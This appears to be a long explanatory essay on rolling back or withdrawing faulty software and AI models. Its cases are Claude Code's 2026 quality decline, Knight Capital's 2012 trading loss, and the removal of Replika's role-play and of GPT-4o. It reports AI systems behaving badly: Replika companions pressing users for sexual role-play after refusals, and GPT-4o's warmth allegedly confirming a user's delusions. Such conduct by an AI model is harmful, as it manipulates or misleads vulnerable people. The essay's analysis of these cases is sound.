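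Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the effort setting easier to notice and change instead of restoring the old default. It added startup notices, an on-screen selector and a keyword, "ultrathink", that requests high effort for a single turn. Most people stayed on medium effort. In early April Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, was still defending medium as the best balance for most users, and said Anthropic tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf. One person replied that they hadn't known about the change until the quality of their output collapsed, and that they had lost perhaps a day of work because of it.

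Most people kept the medium setting, and it is hard to know why. Some were surely happy with faster answers, but others may not have connected a notice about effort with their problem. Anthropic could have restored high effort while it tried out the notices, since a default is among the easiest things to change back in a deployed product. That would have brought back the long waits and used more computing power when demand had "stretched" the company's infrastructure, as it told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Anthropic denies that it ever degrades its models on purpose.

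The company partly gave way on 7 April. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94* lists the new default for business customers and for those who use Claude through an API key or another company's cloud. Anthropic's (2026) Claude Code changelog dates the same change for individual Pro and Max subscribers to 22 April. Anthropic says it had resolved all three problems by 20 April, two days earlier.

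The second fault came from a change meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic intended to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn too. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The bug also stopped the program from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some people hit their usage limits unusually fast.

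Human reviewers, automated reviewers, several layers of tests and Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the root cause. When Anthropic later asked its newer model, Opus 4.7, to review the faulty code along with enough of the surrounding code, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

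Anthropic calls these stale sessions a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) says he has eleven of them open and guesses that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. If many other heavy users work the same way, the harm was considerably larger than "corner case" suggests.

The last change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no ill effect. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction in its next release. Engineers didn't have to know why a word limit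 made the code worse, because they had a single line to remove and a test that showed the difference. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions one user's claim that the instructions stayed in the prompt after the announced rollback.

By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and others said the company had "gaslit" them by implying that nothing was wrong. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. He worried that novices would put serious defects into working software without noticing. Any such defects may have remained after Claude's own faults were fixed.

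### Why a correct rollback can look like a failure

From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active. Reverting only one would have left many users with the other. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to its maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy". An engineer looking for a single cause could have taken his complaint as proof that the effort setting was harmless.

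Overlapping faults lower *p*, the chance that a rollback removes the harm. In the earlier example with a single fault, *p* was 0.63. If other faults are causing 60% of the harm, the same rollback removes about 25% of the harm on average (0.63 × 0.4). The rollback may still be worth doing if users lose little on the older version.

Engineers also learn much less from trying a rollback when there are several faults. In that example, a failed rollback cut the probability that the change was to blame from 70% to about 20%. When other faults are active, the harm will probably continue after the rollback even if the change was partly to blame. If the chance of that is 90%, a failed rollback only cuts the probability that the change was to blame to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.285), or 69%. An engineer who doesn't realise that there are several faults will wrongly clear the change and perhaps put it back.

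Hours after defending the effort setting, Cherny read five transcripts from a dissatisfied user and found that every request had used high effort. He now suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how long to reason, because the turns in which Claude had invented facts contained no reasoning. He suggested switching the feature off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user whose transcripts he had read soon got similar poor results. Anthropic's postmortem does not list adaptive thinking as a cause. The caching bug was still active that week and may have affected some of these sessions, but we can't tell from the exchange whether it did.

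OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex, in the autumn of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team found several small faults behind users' complaints rather than one large one. These included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Engineers who conclude that a failure has many small causes may also have missed a bigger one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, traced some users' slow tools to a security measure that OpenAI had shipped on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The measure removed settings that certain programs need to find their fast libraries, before any diagnostic tool had started. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 11 times as long as it should have. OpenAI had evaluated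 every version from before that release onwards, but the fault appeared only on computers set up in particular ways. OpenAI removed the measure from Codex in January 2026, the day after Fitch reported the problem.

### Reverting everything since the last good date

An operator who can't tell which changes are at fault can revert all of them. At the end of August 2025, Anthropic could in principle have removed all three faults, without diagnosing any of them, by returning its serving code to its state on 4 August.

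The drawbacks of a full rollback grow with every change made since that date. Between 4 March and 20 April 2026, Claude Code went from version 2.1.68 to version 2.1.116. Anthropic's changelog for a few days in mid-April includes protection against commands hidden in file names, and a fix that applies a user's list of forbidden commands even when another command, such as sudo, comes first. If those gaps already existed in early March, a full rollback on 20 April to fix the agent's carelessness would have reopened them, and the agent might have run commands that users had forbidden.

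As a hypothetical example, suppose the faults cause 60 units of harm an hour. Reverting the single change most likely to be responsible removes 25% of the harm, or 15 units, and loses 1 unit of improvements, for a net gain of 14 units an hour. Reverting everything removes 85%, or 51 units, and loses 20 units of improvements, for a net gain of 31. But if the lost changes also include security fixes worth another 40 units an hour, reverting everything leaves users 9 units an hour worse off. An operator can avoid this loss by reapplying the security fixes to the old version, provided engineers have kept them separate from the other changes.

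It can also be hard to identify the last good date. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had stopped reading widely before making edits. She dated the shift to late February and early March, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Cherny answered that she was probably misreading part of the data, since a February update had hidden Claude's reasoning without reducing it. Going back to 3 March would not have been far enough if Laurenzo was right about the timing, but going back further would have discarded good work unnecessarily if Cherny was right.

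Engineers can use bisection on private copies to look for the date when quality dropped. They test the version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeat this within the half where the drop occurred. For 48 versions this takes six tests. But if each test is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time. When two faults overlap, the search finds at most one of them.

Guessing which layer of the software is at fault doesn't help much either. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved faults that had silently degraded answers in two popular open-source serving programs. The causes were spread fairly evenly: 30.6% in the serving framework, 25.5% in the code that defines the model, 24.5% in low-level code for the chips, and 19.4% in numerical precision. One fault lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent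 months pursuing wrong explanations.

Their tool, also called EKKA, speeds this up by running the same prompts through the suspect program and a trusted one and comparing the intermediate results. Some difference is normal because chips round their numbers, so EKKA divides the suspect program's error by the error that rounding alone causes in the trusted program. If the trusted program's rounding error is 0.02 and the suspect program's error is 0.021, the ratio is about 1 and nothing is wrong. If the suspect program's error is 0.3, the ratio is 15. The tool looks for the earliest component at which the ratio rises and stays high. On a set of real faults, it identified the right cause at the first attempt 80% of the time, at about $30 a case. An operator with such a tool has less need to revert everything, because finding the cause may take little longer than rolling back. But engineers still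 have to find prompts that trigger the fault, and Anthropic never managed that for Sonnet 4.

### Keeping the list of suspects short

The number of changes that could have caused a fault is roughly the number an operator releases each day multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices the fault. If an operator releases one change a day and notices the fault after three weeks, engineers have 21 changes to consider. If it notices within a day, they have only one, and they can revert it without knowing how it caused the fault. Halving the release rate shortens the list as much as halving the delay, but it also holds back improvements.

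Anthropic has promised that any change that might make Claude less capable will now go through a wider set of evaluations and a gradual rollout, with a "soak period" to let problems appear. It has also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model. Staged release works much better when changes go out one at a time. In August 2025, two new faults arrived within about a day of each other, so comparing the service before and after could not have distinguished them.

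Giving each change its own off switch makes it quicker to revert, but every switch doubles the number of possible configurations, and engineers can't test them all. Some of Anthropic's engineers were running experimental configurations that differed slightly from the public version of Claude Code, which hid the caching bug. OpenAI removed more than 60 such switches from Codex to narrow its search, and moved all its employees to the setup its customers had. Anthropic now says more of its staff will use the public version. A sensible compromise is probably to keep a switch for each recent change and delete it once the change has proved reliable.

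Noticing faults quickly need not be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 services from ten providers for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave for a single token. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests a change to the weights or the serving code. The study detected 37 suspected changes and put the cost at about $0.14 a year, against $332 for a method that uses benchmark questions. The check can't tell a fault from an improvement, but it shows engineers when something changed.

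An hourly check would have been slow to find the routing error, which *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites as a case of infrastructure altering a model's output. When the error affected 0.8% of requests, the check would have reached the wrong servers about once every five days. At 16%, it would have reached them about every six hours. Anthropic could have found the error sooner by checking each group of servers directly. After 2025, it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

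Even that would have missed the caching bug, because the fault was in Claude Code, not in the serving code. To catch it, an automated test would have had to start a task in the public version, leave it idle for more than an hour and then resume it, as Willison often does.

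## Knight Capital in 2012: a rollback that spread the fault

Anthropic's rollbacks at worst left some of Claude's faults in place, but when the American stockbroker Knight Capital rolled back its trading software on 1 August 2012, the fault spread to more machines. The software was not an AI model, but Knight's staff also had to decide whether to roll back before they knew the cause, and they had far less time. The company lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes.

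Most public knowledge of the mechanism comes from the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

### How the fault reached all eight servers

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, took customers' orders and sent them to the exchanges, often as several smaller orders. It ran on eight servers.

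SMARS still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change. The defect was harmless as long as Power Peg stayed off.

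In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code recognised the programme's orders by a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. The same flag had switched on Power Peg years earlier, so Knight meant to delete Power Peg and have the flag start only the new function. It began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked.

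The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market without stopping. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working.

| | Seven servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Old code, no flagged orders: harmless | Old code, no flagged orders: harmless |
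| Market opens on 1 August | New code, flagged orders: correct | Old code, flagged orders: runaway trading |
| After the rollback | Old code, flagged orders: runaway trading | Old code, flagged orders: runaway trading |

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The company first put its loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

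Hardly any of the trades could be undone. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* reports that the exchange reviewed 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. Knight survived by giving investors most of the company in return for $400 million.

The SEC did not say when staff removed the new code or how much of the loss followed. If the flagged orders were spread evenly across the servers, one in eight set off Power Peg before the rollback and all of them did afterwards, so new runaway orders would have started eight times as often. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) describes a New York Times analysis that found trading on the exchange peaked at 9:58 a.m., at six times its recent average. The rollback may have contributed to that peak, but the timing alone isn't enough to show that it did.

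### What went wrong besides the missed server

Knight restored the old code without restoring the conditions in which it had been safe. The code had run safely for years because no order carried the flag. On 1 August customers were sending flagged orders, and they continued after the rollback. A complete rollback would also have meant refusing those orders, in effect withdrawing from the new programme. Practising the rollback in July, as Mace recommends, would have exposed the danger only if the practice had included flagged orders.

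Staff also seem to have treated the eight servers as one updated system, when only the server without the update was failing. They had reason to suspect the update, since the trouble began on the first morning that customers used it. A chart of orders entering and leaving each server would have shown which one was failing, but Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in. Disconnecting the eighth server would have stopped the runaway trading, and copying the new code to that server would have repaired it.

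From 8:01 that morning, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Bloomberg News reports that staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

Knight had no tested way to stop the trading. The SEC found no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC did not say that an off switch was physically missing. Some of Knight's other trading strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but nothing enforced the $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. The screen that managers watched didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

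In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, defends the responders. He argues that the SEC compared Knight's conduct with its rules but never explained why each step made sense to the people taking it. He says it is unsurprising that a team would try going back to the last working version soon after a release. Nobody outside Knight knows why the team thought this would help.

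Allspaw is right that the rollback was a reasonable guess, and the problem with the eighth server looks much more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. His defence is less convincing for Knight's lack of a way to stop trading, which it could have prepared beforehand. One reader replied to him that since 2010 the SEC had required limits at the point where orders leave for the market.

### Why a shutdown would have worked

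A rollback stops the harm only if it removes the fault, and Knight's rollback left the fault in place. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have blocked every order, whichever server or version had produced it. Staff could have done this knowing only that the orders were wrong, and senior people saw a large volume of unwanted positions building up as soon as the market opened.

Exchange officials also noticed the problem. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), they called Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several more times before deciding to shut the firm off. If Knight had disconnected the router at 9:40, it would have avoided about $360 million of the loss, assuming the loss built up evenly over the 45 minutes. The true saving might have been larger because trading was lighter in the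 first few minutes.

Knight's decision to leave the router connected while staff searched for the cause did at least as much damage as its decision to revert. The case therefore doesn't support waiting for a diagnosis, though it does support shutting down instead of rolling back under some conditions, which the cost rule can define more exactly.

The letters *h*, *p* and *c* mean what they did before, and so do *q* and *w*, the chance and the extra hourly harm of a rollback that backfires. Let *c*ₛ be the value users lose per hour with no service at all. If both actions are equally quick and have the same fixed cost, a certain shutdown is better than a rollback when:

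(1 − p)·h + q·w > cₛ − c

The left side is the harm the operator should expect to remain after a rollback or be caused by it. The right side is the extra value users lose when they have nothing instead of the older version.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Suppose a responder had given the rollback a 0.7 chance of working and a 0.05 chance of spreading the fault to all eight servers, adding seven times the original harm. The left side, the expected loss with a rollback, is then 3 + 3.5 = $6.5 million a minute. SMARS carried roughly a tenth of Knight's trading, so a minute without it can hardly have cost that much, and disconnecting it first was the better option. On the same guesses, the rollback was still better than doing nothing by up to $3.5 million a minute, which is another reason not to judge the responders harshly.

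If staff had disconnected the router, they could have removed the new code, sent a few flagged test orders and seen Power Peg generate orders uncontrollably without any reaching the market.

For a chatbot with a milder fault, the comparison usually favors a rollback over a shutdown. In the earlier example, *h* was 100, a shutdown caused users 200 units of harm an hour, and the older version caused them 10. If the rollback has a 0.7 chance of success and a 0.05 chance of adding 200 units of harm an hour, the left side is 30 + 10 = 40 and the right side is 190, so the operator should roll back.

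### Has the fallback run under present conditions?

A responder can ask within a minute or two whether the older version has ever handled today's inputs. At Knight, the only server running the old code on flagged orders was the eighth, which was failing. An older version's long record under other conditions is not enough. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, lists as good practice reviewing an established trading algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in a new market.

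The following comparison is an inference from trading and cloud software, not a description of what AI companies do. The closest AI equivalent to Knight's mistake is probably restoring an old model but keeping the tools set up for a newer one. Suppose an operator lets a new coding agent delete files because the model reliably asks first. A month later, the operator restores the old weights for an unrelated reason and leaves the permission in place. The old model never had that permission and may delete files without asking. A system prompt written for the newer model could cause similar trouble if it omits a warning that only the old model needed.

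If the old weights are already loaded on a test machine, a responder can replay 50 recent requests through them in minutes. The replay should use the current system prompt and imitation tools that record each action without carrying it out. Like a small canary release, this test can miss a rare fault. If the old model mishandles 1% of requests, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 50 replays will fail.

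### Have data or settings changed since?

The most common reason Amazon's cloud division, AWS, cannot roll back is a change in how programs store or exchange data, according to its *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them.

AWS avoids this by splitting such a change into two steps. Engineers first update every server to read both formats but keep writing the old one. After confirming that they haven't missed a server and waiting a few days, they switch the servers to writing the new format. They can safely undo this second step because every server can read both formats, but they can't safely undo both steps.

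Knight could have done something similar by deleting Power Peg from all eight servers, checking each one, and only then accepting flagged orders. A new flag would have been even simpler, since the old code would presumably have ignored it.

The sequence of a rollback also matters. AWS generally updates the programs that read data before those that write it, and rolls them back in the reverse sequence. By that logic, Knight should have stopped the flagged orders before removing the code that handled them correctly.

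An AI product could easily repeat Knight's mistake with the flag. Suppose a setting called "auto" lets the old version of an agent run commands without asking, but lets the new version decide how long to think. If the operator restores the old version and keeps everyone's settings, each user who chose automatic thinking has unknowingly let the old agent run commands without asking. Stored user memory can cause less noticeable failures. A newer model might save the note "dose as in the attached scan", and an older model that can't read images would have to answer without knowing the dose.

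To check for this quickly, a responder needs a list of the settings, tools and data formats that have changed since the fallback last served users. AWS stores a version number with its data. An AI operator that did the same could also withhold newer memories from the older model until someone has looked at them. But a list covers only what engineers know about, and Anthropic's engineers did not know what the workaround in Claude's serving code was hiding.

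The responder should also check which version every server is running, before and after the rollback. AWS warns that many deployment tools let users count a release as successful once a minimum number of machines have accepted it. For an AI model, the check should cover the weights, system prompt, filters and serving code in each region, because a partial rollback could produce an untested combination.

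### Is there a stop that does not depend on the diagnosis?

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) lists controls that might have contained Knight's loss. They include a kill switch and limits on the number of orders in a given period, the size of a position and the money a firm can lose. All of these can work before anyone knows why the orders are wrong.

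For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a switch at the gateway that blocks all responses, whichever model produced them. An agent needs more, because it may already have scheduled emails or started programs that will continue without it. British trading rules require a kill switch that immediately cancels orders the market has not yet carried out, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains. An AI operator would similarly have to cancel the agent's pending actions and revoke the passwords and keys it uses. An hourly cap on deletions or payments could limit the damage before anyone notices.

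Switching off a component can also cause a failure. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, used a kill switch to disable an internal testing tool. The switch had worked in several earlier incidents, and engineers followed the standard procedure, but they had never used the switch on that type of rule. Doing so triggered a bug that caused errors across the company's network until engineers rolled the change back, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*. Operators should rehearse a stop on every kind of component they may need to switch off, starting with a small share of traffic.

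## Replika and GPT-4o: the harm done by taking a model away

People can become attached to a chatbot in a way that nobody was attached to Knight Capital's trading router. In February 2023 the makers of Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, stopped the companions from taking part in sexual role-play. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users of both products described grief, and both companies partly reversed their decisions, Replika's after about seven weeks and OpenAI within days. Withdrawing a model can therefore harm users, even as a default precaution, though it is hard to say how much.

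### What Replika removed, and why

Replika's users can set up their companion as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. The app had 2 million users in early 2023, of whom 250,000 paid, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Filters begin to block some sexual conversations, by one blogger's account |
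| 2 February | Italy's data protection authority orders Replika's owner, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy |
| Early February | Companions in every country start refusing sexual role-play |
| 12 February | Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, says the filters are "here to stay" |
| 24 March | Kuyda offers the earlier version to everyone who joined before 1 February |
| 31 March | Luka tells the regulator that only users active on 1 February can have sexual conversations |
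| 22 June | The regulator suspends its order, on conditions |

Luka itself decided to remove sexual role-play outside Italy; the Italian order did not require it. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) covers only people in Italy and is based mainly on Replika's lack of an age check and its unsuitable replies to children. Luka complied by blocking the app in Italy.

Luka's reasons are less clear. Kuyda told Reuters that the change had nothing to do with the Italian order or with investors, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. The blog post *replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023) somewhat supports her by dating the first filters to January, before the order. But *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025) summarises a letter of 31 March in which Luka listed the restriction among the steps it had taken to satisfy the regulator.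 Business Insider (2023) notes that the feature also ended shortly after Vice reported complaints about sexually aggressive companions. Luka was probably responding to several pressures.

Those complaints described a real harm. According to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, some users said in 2021 that their companions pressed them for sexual role-play after they had refused or had mentioned that they were underage. Luka could have protected many of these people by adding an age check and making sexual role-play opt-in. Some children would still have been exposed, because a check that only asks for a date of birth is easy to cheat, but adults who had chosen and paid for the feature could have kept it.

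Luka made the change without announcing it, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who considered himself married to his chatbot companion, Lily Rose, found one day that she rebuffed him. He told Reuters that the worst part was the isolation, because he didn't know how to tell anyone he was grieving.

### Measuring users' distress

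Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has led much of the research on these reactions. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023 (*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, 2024). The forums received about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day after it. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022.

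The effect size for that comparison with 2022 (Cohen's d) was 1.84, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Because the figure compares days rather than people, it means that the forums' mood changed far more than it usually varies from day to day. It doesn't measure how much the average user suffered.

Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Software that searches for phrases makes mistakes, so the researchers also read 100 posts that appeared to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, and 32 blamed it on changes to Replika.

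The team has since published a larger study, which Boles (2026) describes in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues*. It covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after both Replika's February 2023 update and the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
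| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

The two studies cover the same Replika update, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first. The percentages also don't measure how many users were distressed. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative, and after an update 40 people who rarely post each add an angry one. The negative share rises to 38% (53 of 140), even though the regular posters feel no worse. Those 40 people may be distressed, but they could be 40 out of thousands of users or out of millions.

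De Freitas told the Gazette that the research captures language and is not a clinical assessment, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most. A 30-day window is also too short to show lasting harm. Researchers would need to assess the same people before the update and again months later, and compare them with similar people whose chatbot had not changed.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

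When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it made the new model ChatGPT's default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person wrote of a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Another had used the model as a creative partner and called its sudden loss a huge blow to their business.

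Lai also found that posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely to demand rights or consent (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Just over half of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", made such demands. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger, though perhaps not the grief, by leaving GPT-4o in the menu. The evidence is thin, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, and somebody who writes "forced" is likely to mention rights anyway.

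OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since made its newer models friendlier and easier to customise, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure may understate demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only to paying users. If the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, that total includes many people who could not have chosen GPT-4o.

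Developers kept access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models, but that access is also ending, in stages. The Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the oldest version would stop on 23 October 2026. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o will be removed from the API.

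The campaign was still active in October 2026, and one supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights. This would give the campaigners almost everything they wanted, but if someone later found that GPT-4o did serious harm, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies or make their owners install a filter.

### The people GPT-4o had allegedly harmed

GPT-4o is also the model OpenAI rolled back in April 2025, and Allan Brooks was probably using the restored version when ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. Adler also described a distressed ChatGPT user who died. Neither case proves how much of the harm the model caused. In its retirement notice, OpenAI gave no safety reason for removing GPT-4o.

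The people who loved GPT-4o and the people it harmed may have been responding to the same qualities. A model that is always warm and rarely disagrees can comfort a lonely person, but it can also confirm a delusion. Some people may have been in both groups. Brooks, for example, presumably valued his conversations until he realised what had happened. Protests against a withdrawal are therefore poor evidence that a model was safe, just as favourable user ratings were poor evidence about the April update.

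But the protests do show that people lost something, including people who understood what a chatbot is. When the companion app Soulmate was shutting down, dozens of its users responded to a request that the researcher Jaime Banks had posted on an online forum. She told Scientific American that they expressed deep grief while understanding that the chatbot was not a real person.

### What restoring access does not repair

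Luka and OpenAI could restore access quickly because they had kept the old versions. Butterworth switched the earlier Lily Rose back on at three in the morning and found her as enthusiastic as before. But he now knew the company could take her away, and Tong's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that he worried the developers would forget her and let her become obsolete.

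In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 people who used AI companions to imagine an update. In some versions the companion stayed the same, and in others it turned cold and rejected them. To test whether being able to go back made a difference, the researchers also told half of the participants that they could return to the original companion. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale of up to 100.

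| | No way back | Option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When people had no option to revert, the cold companion raised mourning by about 42 points. Having the option reduced mourning by about 12 points (d = 0.44, a small to medium effect), so more than two thirds of the rise remained. The option also made people mourn slightly more when nothing had changed, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference. These people only imagined the update and did not get a companion back, so a real restoration might help much more.

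The Reddit studies don't answer this question for Replika, because their data end before Luka restored the feature. For ChatGPT, most of the 30 days came after paying users had GPT-4o back, and negative posts still averaged 33%. Some of those complaints may have been about GPT-5's ordinary faults, and without daily figures we can't tell how quickly users' mood recovered.

Restoring a model can also make a later withdrawal harder to accept. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of a paper from the MIT Media Lab, reports that people who think a loss is reversible may get stuck trying to recover the old companion. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back once, so GPT-4o's users had good reason to hope that protest would work again.

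The cost rule includes a fixed cost of switching, *K*, and these cases show that grief and lost trust can be a large part of *K*. In the earlier example, *K* was 500, and reverting was better as long as *K* stayed below 5,760. Suppose 100,000 users are attached to the current version, and losing it harms 1% of them by 5 units each. *K* rises to 5,500, and reverting is only slightly better than waiting. If losing it harms 2% of them, *K* rises to 10,500 and waiting is better.

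### Is dependence part of the harm?

One reply is that a chatbot has already harmed the people who can't bear to lose it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. On this view, an operator that keeps a model to spare its users grief is prolonging a harmful attachment.

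A 12-month study of adults in four countries found that lonely people sought companionship from chatbots and that this may have made them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who turn to companions for emotional support. But De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which companions reduced loneliness, and De Freitas told the Gazette that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient. Both findings could be right if companions comfort people in the short term and isolate some of them over months.

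Even if dependence is harmful, ending it suddenly can hurt. Doctors often reduce a sedative gradually, even for patients who should never have become dependent on it, because stopping at once can be dangerous. In the cost rule, dependence raises both the harm of each further hour and the fixed cost of switching, so it is a reason to withdraw the model carefully rather than keep it forever.

It is also a reason to stop new people from becoming attached while the operator decides what to do about existing users. Luka eventually did this in March 2023, when it restored sexual role-play for earlier users but not for new ones. If it had done so from the start, it could have limited the problem without taking the feature away from anyone.

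Operators also have a motive to exaggerate users' grief. Replika's former head of AI told Reuters that the company favoured sexual role-play once it saw this could increase subscriptions, although Kuyda disputed that it had lured users with promises of sex. A company that earns money from users' attachment should not be the only judge of whether withdrawing a model would hurt them too much.

### Softening a withdrawal

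Some ways of reducing the distress take almost no time, while others leave the faulty model running. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Benefit to users | Delay to the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation inside the app | They know that the company changed the model and why | Minutes to hours |
| Contacts for crisis support | People in serious distress know where to turn | Almost none if the text is ready |
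| Saved conversations that users can read but not continue | They keep a record of the relationship | None, since it can follow later |
| Advance notice | They can move their work and say goodbye | Days or weeks |
| Temporary access for existing users | They can leave at their own pace | Weeks or months for those users |

An explanation might have helped Replika's users in particular, because some experienced the new refusals as romantic rejection. In February 2023 the forum's volunteer moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Luka could have put the same links in the app.

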